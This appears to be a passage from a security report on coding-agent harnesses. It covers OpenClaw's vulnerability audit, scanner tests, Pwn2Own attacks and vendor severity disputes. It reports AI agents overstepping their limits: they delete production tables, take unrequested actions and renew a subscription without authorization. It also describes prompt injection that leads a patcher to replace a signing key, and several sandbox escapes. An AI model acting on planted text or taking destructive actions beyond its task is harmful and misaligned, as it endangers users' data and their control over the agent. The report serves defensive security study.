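A check that works perfectly can still enforce the wrong limit. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the 39 papers assumed an honest policy author, and that none dealt with mistakes in writing the policy. Such mistakes are easy to make. Flowsh's test configuration treats data from package registries as trusted because installing ordinary software would otherwise cause constant prompts. If an agent with a trusted context chose on its own to download a malicious package from one of those registries, the download would not make the agent's label untrusted.

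People who maintain a permission policy will tend to fix missing permissions, because a task fails and somebody complains, and overlook permissions that are too broad, because these cause no visible problem until an attacker finds them. Policies will therefore grow broader over time. Harnesses could counter this by recording which permissions a task used and suggesting that the user remove the rest. That would not catch a permission that was used legitimately once but is dangerous in general.

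### When the agent misuses permission it needs

The patcher in the signing key example must be able to edit source code. If planted text reaches the patcher directly, and its capability covers all of `src/`, the patcher can replace the key. Limiting the capability to the file with the bug would prevent this, unless that file also holds the key.

Information-flow labels help less here than against leaks. An agent has to read a stranger's code to fix it, so the labels mark both a legitimate fix and a backdoor as untrusted. If the harness blocked every change derived from untrusted text, the agent couldn't repair anything in the project. Flowsh allows these changes in the working folder and protects only particular files, such as those that start programs automatically.

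The same problem arises when the model makes a mistake without an attacker's influence. When the invoice agent described earlier renews a subscription without authorization, its context may contain only trusted company data, so the labels give no reason to stop it. Flowsh's default rule is meant to stop attackers, so it also lets an agent that has read only trusted text send private data anywhere. Kim and colleagues point out that an administrator can remove this exception to catch the model's own mistakes, but more actions would then need approval.

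When a task needs a permission, the remaining protection is to delay the effects of using it until someone has examined them. The patcher can edit a copy of the project, and the developer can review the changes before merging them. An edit to the signing key would stand out in a repair meant to change one date calculation, but a few altered characters in the function being repaired might not.

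## How common these flaws are and who is responsible for fixing them

Nobody knows what share of agent harnesses have serious flaws. The largest body of evidence comes from OpenClaw, whose source code is public. Its developers have published hundreds of advisories, each describing a flaw and the versions it affects.

### The OpenClaw audit

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues collected the 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They dropped 130 because they couldn't trace the fix and 26 because the affected files contained no code their tools could scan. Of the remaining 446 flaws, 12 are critical in severity, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low.

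The researchers sorted the flaws into five classes by where untrusted data reaches a privileged operation. For each class, they wrote a yes-or-no check that the harness has to make before it performs the operation.

| Class | Question | Typical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Is this text safe to place among trusted instructions? | Outside text reaches the agent's memory |
| Tool and skill execution | Is this value safe to pass to the program that will run it? | A value becomes part of a command |
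| Permission and isolation | Does this action stay within its sandbox, folder and size limit? | A link leads outside the permitted folder |
| Network and communication | Is this address, log line or error message safe to send? | A password appears in a log |
| Authentication and authorization | May this caller use this function? | A missing check lets anyone in |

According to one advisory in the first class, OpenClaw copied the name of the agent's working folder into its system prompt without cleaning it. Whoever named the folder could therefore add text to the agent's most trusted instructions.

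Zhang and colleagues gave every advisory a class and counted types of weakness, but they did not publish totals for the classes. Authorization bypass was the most common type, with 77 advisories, followed by path traversal with 31 and command injection with 30. Programmers have made these mistakes for decades, but the mistakes do more damage in a harness because it has no internal boundary to contain a fault in one part.

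*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) divides a largely overlapping set of 470 advisories by component. The gateway accounts for 121, the connections to chat services for 119, the checks on commands for 77, the sandbox for 39, and plugins and skills for 28. Only 11, or 2.3%, concern the context. An advisory normally describes a mistake that a programmer can correct, unlike a model's tendency to act on planted text, so the low figure doesn't show that prompt injection is rare.

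### What automated scanners find

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether software could find such flaws before attackers do. Their system, ClawAudit, adds rules for the kinds of code found in harnesses to Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used tools that search source code for risky patterns. They based the rules on the 229 advisories published before April 1, then tested the rules once on the 217 published later.

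| Tool | Flaws detected with standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 47 of 217 (21.7%) | 145 of 217 (66.8%) |
| CodeQL | 30 of 217 (13.8%) | 163 of 217 (75.1%) |

The standard rules mostly cover mistakes common in websites and include little about loading skills or writing to an agent's memory, so they miss most of these flaws. ClawAudit did about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, which suggests that its rules describe recurring mistakes, not just the examples the researchers had studied.

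The scoring was generous, though. The researchers counted a flaw as detected if ClawAudit raised any alarm, even an unrelated one, in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw. A set of rules that raised more false alarms would therefore tend to score higher. The percentages show how often ClawAudit would point an auditor to the right file, not how often it would find the flaw itself.

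Most of the alarms ClawAudit raised on OpenClaw's live code appear to be false. It raised 3,473 with Semgrep and 3,756 with CodeQL. A reviewer checked 25 from each set and judged three in each sample to be correct, a precision of 12%. Precision across all the alarms may be lower still, because the reviewer sampled from many different rules and found no correct alarms from the rules that raised the most. Even a correct alarm meant only that the code matched the risky pattern, and the reviewer did not test whether an attacker could exploit it.

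ClawAudit works best when the mistake follows a recognizable pattern in the code. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws in which OpenClaw followed a link to a forbidden file, while ClawAudit found 13. It did much worse on incomplete denylists, finding six of 16 with Semgrep and eight with CodeQL. A denylist that lacks an entry looks like any other denylist, so detecting the gap would require information about what the list was supposed to block.

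### Why one project does not give a rate

The number of advisories depends on how many people are looking for flaws. OpenClaw gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars within weeks of becoming popular, and researchers followed. According to Suwansathit and colleagues, a coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories by mid-February, and another 150 appeared in the last 12 days of that month. A few searchers found many of them, and the security company AISLE credits itself with 15 of the first 73. In *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), the Chinese security company 360 described the total by May as "conspicuously high" compared with similar projects. That could mean that OpenClaw's developers are unusually careless, that researchers have examined it unusually closely, or both.

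The mix of flaws also changed as people searched in different places. Flaws in command checks fell from 24.2% of the advisories in a February count to 16.4% in April, even though their number rose from 46 to 77. Repeated mistakes also affect the totals. OpenClaw has 15 connections to chat services, each with its own code for deciding who may give the agent orders. Several relied on details that senders can change about themselves, and this same misunderstanding produced many advisories.

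Counting flaws by severity can miss the worst problems, because the advisories rate each flaw separately. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high, that an attacker could combine to run programs on the user's machine without logging in.

Advisory counts can miss flaws in commercial products, such as one in Claude Code's sandbox. *Even Claude agrees*, a news story about that flaw, reports that Anthropic had found and fixed it before an outside researcher reported it. A spokesperson said "anyone can view" the fix in the sandbox's public source code, but a reader would have to go through the code changes to find it.

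Measuring how common these flaws are would require choosing harnesses without regard to their reputation and examining each with the same effort. Comparative tests such as GuardFall come closer, but each covers one kind of flaw in a hand-picked group. Surveys of MCP servers at least have a known total number of servers. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found ordinary vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Kumar and colleagues' scan flagged 86% of 222 servers, but it counted any pattern that might be a weakness, and a difference in definitions alone can produce a gap this large.

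### Pwn2Own Berlin 2026

Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers compete for prize money by demonstrating working attacks on popular products on stage. The Berlin event in May 2026 introduced a category for coding agents. According to Rashidi, an entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, and exploit the agent during a common use. The rules excluded "model jailbreaks or prompt outputs that do not cross security boundaries" and attacks that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes".

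Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, recorded the results for the organizers day by day. The table adds up all three days.

| Product | Attempts | New flaw | Flaw already known | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first day, a team won the category's largest award, $40,000, for exploiting Codex with a single flaw. Both new attacks on Cursor came on the second day, when Childs also recorded the attack on Claude Desktop.

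A flaw counts as known if the vendor had already heard of it, or if someone had disclosed it or used it earlier in the contest. On the first day, one attack on Codex and one on Claude Code succeeded using flaws that the vendors already knew about but that were still exploitable in the versions on stage. On the third day, Childs recorded two more successful attacks on Claude Code, neither with a new flaw. Claude Code's zero in the second column is therefore weak evidence that it is safer. The zero may only reflect that more people had already searched it for flaws.

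Ten of the 11 attempts worked, but that isn't an ordinary attacker's chance of success, since contestants prepare in advance and enter because they think they have a working attack. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), by a member of the company that runs the contest, also reports that the organizers turned some entries away and that an unexpectedly large number of teams withdrew. The contest does show that all three of the main coding agents had flaws that skilled people could exploit through ordinary use.

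Trend Micro could not yet publish details of the problems in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, but it traces them to similar sources. Over the years, the developer tools beneath the agents have gained powerful features that have become liabilities, and the agents ask users to accept risks they may not be able to judge. Contestants who used coding agents to search for flaws reported many false alarms at that stage, the same trouble ClawAudit had.

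### Where research is thin

Academic research has concentrated on how attackers mislead the model. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, selected from 743 records. It assigns 66% of them to what it calls the perception layer, which includes prompt injection and jailbreaks, and only four papers (4.7%) to the action layer, which covers misuse of tools, code injection and sandbox escapes. Papers on attacks outnumbered those on defenses by 3.9 to one.

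The imbalance is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. Hossain and colleagues recorded one main vulnerability for each paper, so a study of planted text that makes an agent misuse a tool might be counted only under perception. Their search terms included "prompt injection", but they could have missed papers by operating-system researchers, who might use different terms. The review also stops in December 2025, and nearly all the work on harnesses described here came later.

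Rashidi's July 2026 review covers that newer work, including five papers on isolation and six on access control. None compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark, so a company choosing whether to work on a stronger sandbox or narrower permissions has no direct comparison to guide it. The researchers also tested their defenses against attacks they had devised themselves. One access-control system cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%, but nobody has tested it against the existing bypasses that ShellSieve found in real denylists.

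### Who is responsible when the user trusted the project

Google judged both of Pillar Security's Antigravity findings hard to exploit and lowered their severity. According to Cohen and colleagues, who quote Google's wording, it filed them under "Other valid security vulnerabilities" and said that exploiting one of them required "social engineering or trusting a repository with indirect prompt injection". It also called each report "of exceptional quality". Pillar replied, according to The Next Web, that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for people who use these agents.

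The vendors have a reasonable argument. A developer who downloads a hostile project and runs its tests can lose control of the machine even when no AI is involved, and nobody considers that a flaw in the terminal. If every harmful result of running a stranger's code counted as a flaw in the tool that ran it, the term would be too broad to be useful. Severity ratings also help a company decide what to fix first, and an attack that requires a particular person to open a particular project is harder to carry out than one that works on any machine connected to the internet.

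But a sandbox is meant to protect users if the project turns out to be hostile. A user who trusts a folder and leaves the sandbox on has agreed to let the agent work there within limits. If those limits fail, the user's having trusted the folder is a poor reason to discount the failure. Pwn2Own's rules similarly allowed a repository controlled by the attacker as a normal starting point. They would probably have excluded the first Antigravity attack, which worked only if the user had let commands run without approval. Google also lowered the severity of the second attack, which bypassed Secure Mode.

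SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic took four days to reject Armadin's March 20, 2026, report on Claude Cowork for Windows. Anthropic argued that the attacker must already be able to run code on the user's computer. That argument is stronger than Google's, because in Google's case the attacker is the author of a malicious repository, who starts with no access.

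Anthropic's later decision on SharedRoot, the attack on Cowork for Mac, is harder to defend on these grounds, since the attack began with a message to the agent. The attack also involved more than one company's software. Techzine reports that the Linux kernel weakness it used had a severity of 7.8 and that a patch came out in mid-June, before the researchers published. A kernel update would have stopped this attack, but it would not have removed the virtual machine's writable connection to the Mac's files, which Anthropic had chosen to include and which another attack could use.

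Even a flaw that everyone agrees is real can have two severity ratings. Rashidi gives 7.5 (high) for the Claude Code flaw that exposed API keys before the user had trusted the project, while the NVD entry cited earlier lists 5.3 (medium). The scores probably come from different versions of the rating system. A company that fixes only high-severity flaws would fix this one under the first score but not the second, so it should also ask what an attacker needs beforehand and what the attack lets them do that they couldn't already do.

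### Flaws without a CVE

A CVE number lets a company check which machines have the affected version of a product, install the fix and confirm that the problem is gone. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a case where there was nothing to assign a CVE number to.

Three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts because they slowed work. Their computers also held credentials for the company's production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in production while debugging. The developers had recently created those tables as temporary copies, so the deletions were authorized and the company lost nothing. But no control distinguished temporary tables from those full of customer records, so an agent working on another task could have deleted customer data.

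Each component had worked as designed. The harness allowed users to turn off prompts, the credentials were valid, and the database ran commands from an authorized account. No vendor could have fixed this with a new version, because the danger came from the combination of components. Responsibility was also divided, since the developers controlled the prompts while other staff may have controlled the credentials and the database. Each group could reasonably have thought its own part was acceptable.

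The same reasoning applies to the developer whose token covers both a public and a private repository. The problem can also arise without an attacker. In the study mentioned earlier, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed one sentence about the limits of the task. The agent had permission for all of those actions. Anthropic warns that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at "routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down".

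Salomon and colleagues propose that companies keep their own record of such cases, which they call agentic posture vulnerabilities. A case qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. The combination of access and settings lasts beyond a single event.
2. It affects a kind of task that people routinely give the agent.
3. The agent can cause a serious effect.
4. That effect goes beyond what the agent was supposed to do, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence to investigate.

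The second condition keeps the list manageable by excluding tasks that nobody would assign. The fourth is harder to apply because someone has to reconstruct the agent's assignment from instructions, tickets and company policy. Salomon and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer, which calls for a review and doesn't automatically count as a violation.

For the database case, they recommend read-only access by default, temporary write access when a task requires it, and separate authorization before anyone changes the structure of a production database. The company should close the record only after testing every affected setup and confirming that the production database blocks the deletion or requires that authorization. An alert for the command the agents used would not be enough, because the next agent might do the same damage with a different command.

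Salomon and colleagues work for the vendor Bluebear Security. They base the case on confidential records and say it isn't evidence of how often such combinations occur. Under their proposal, security teams would also have to maintain another list. But a company that tracks only CVEs could install every update on release day and still leave its agents able to delete the production database.
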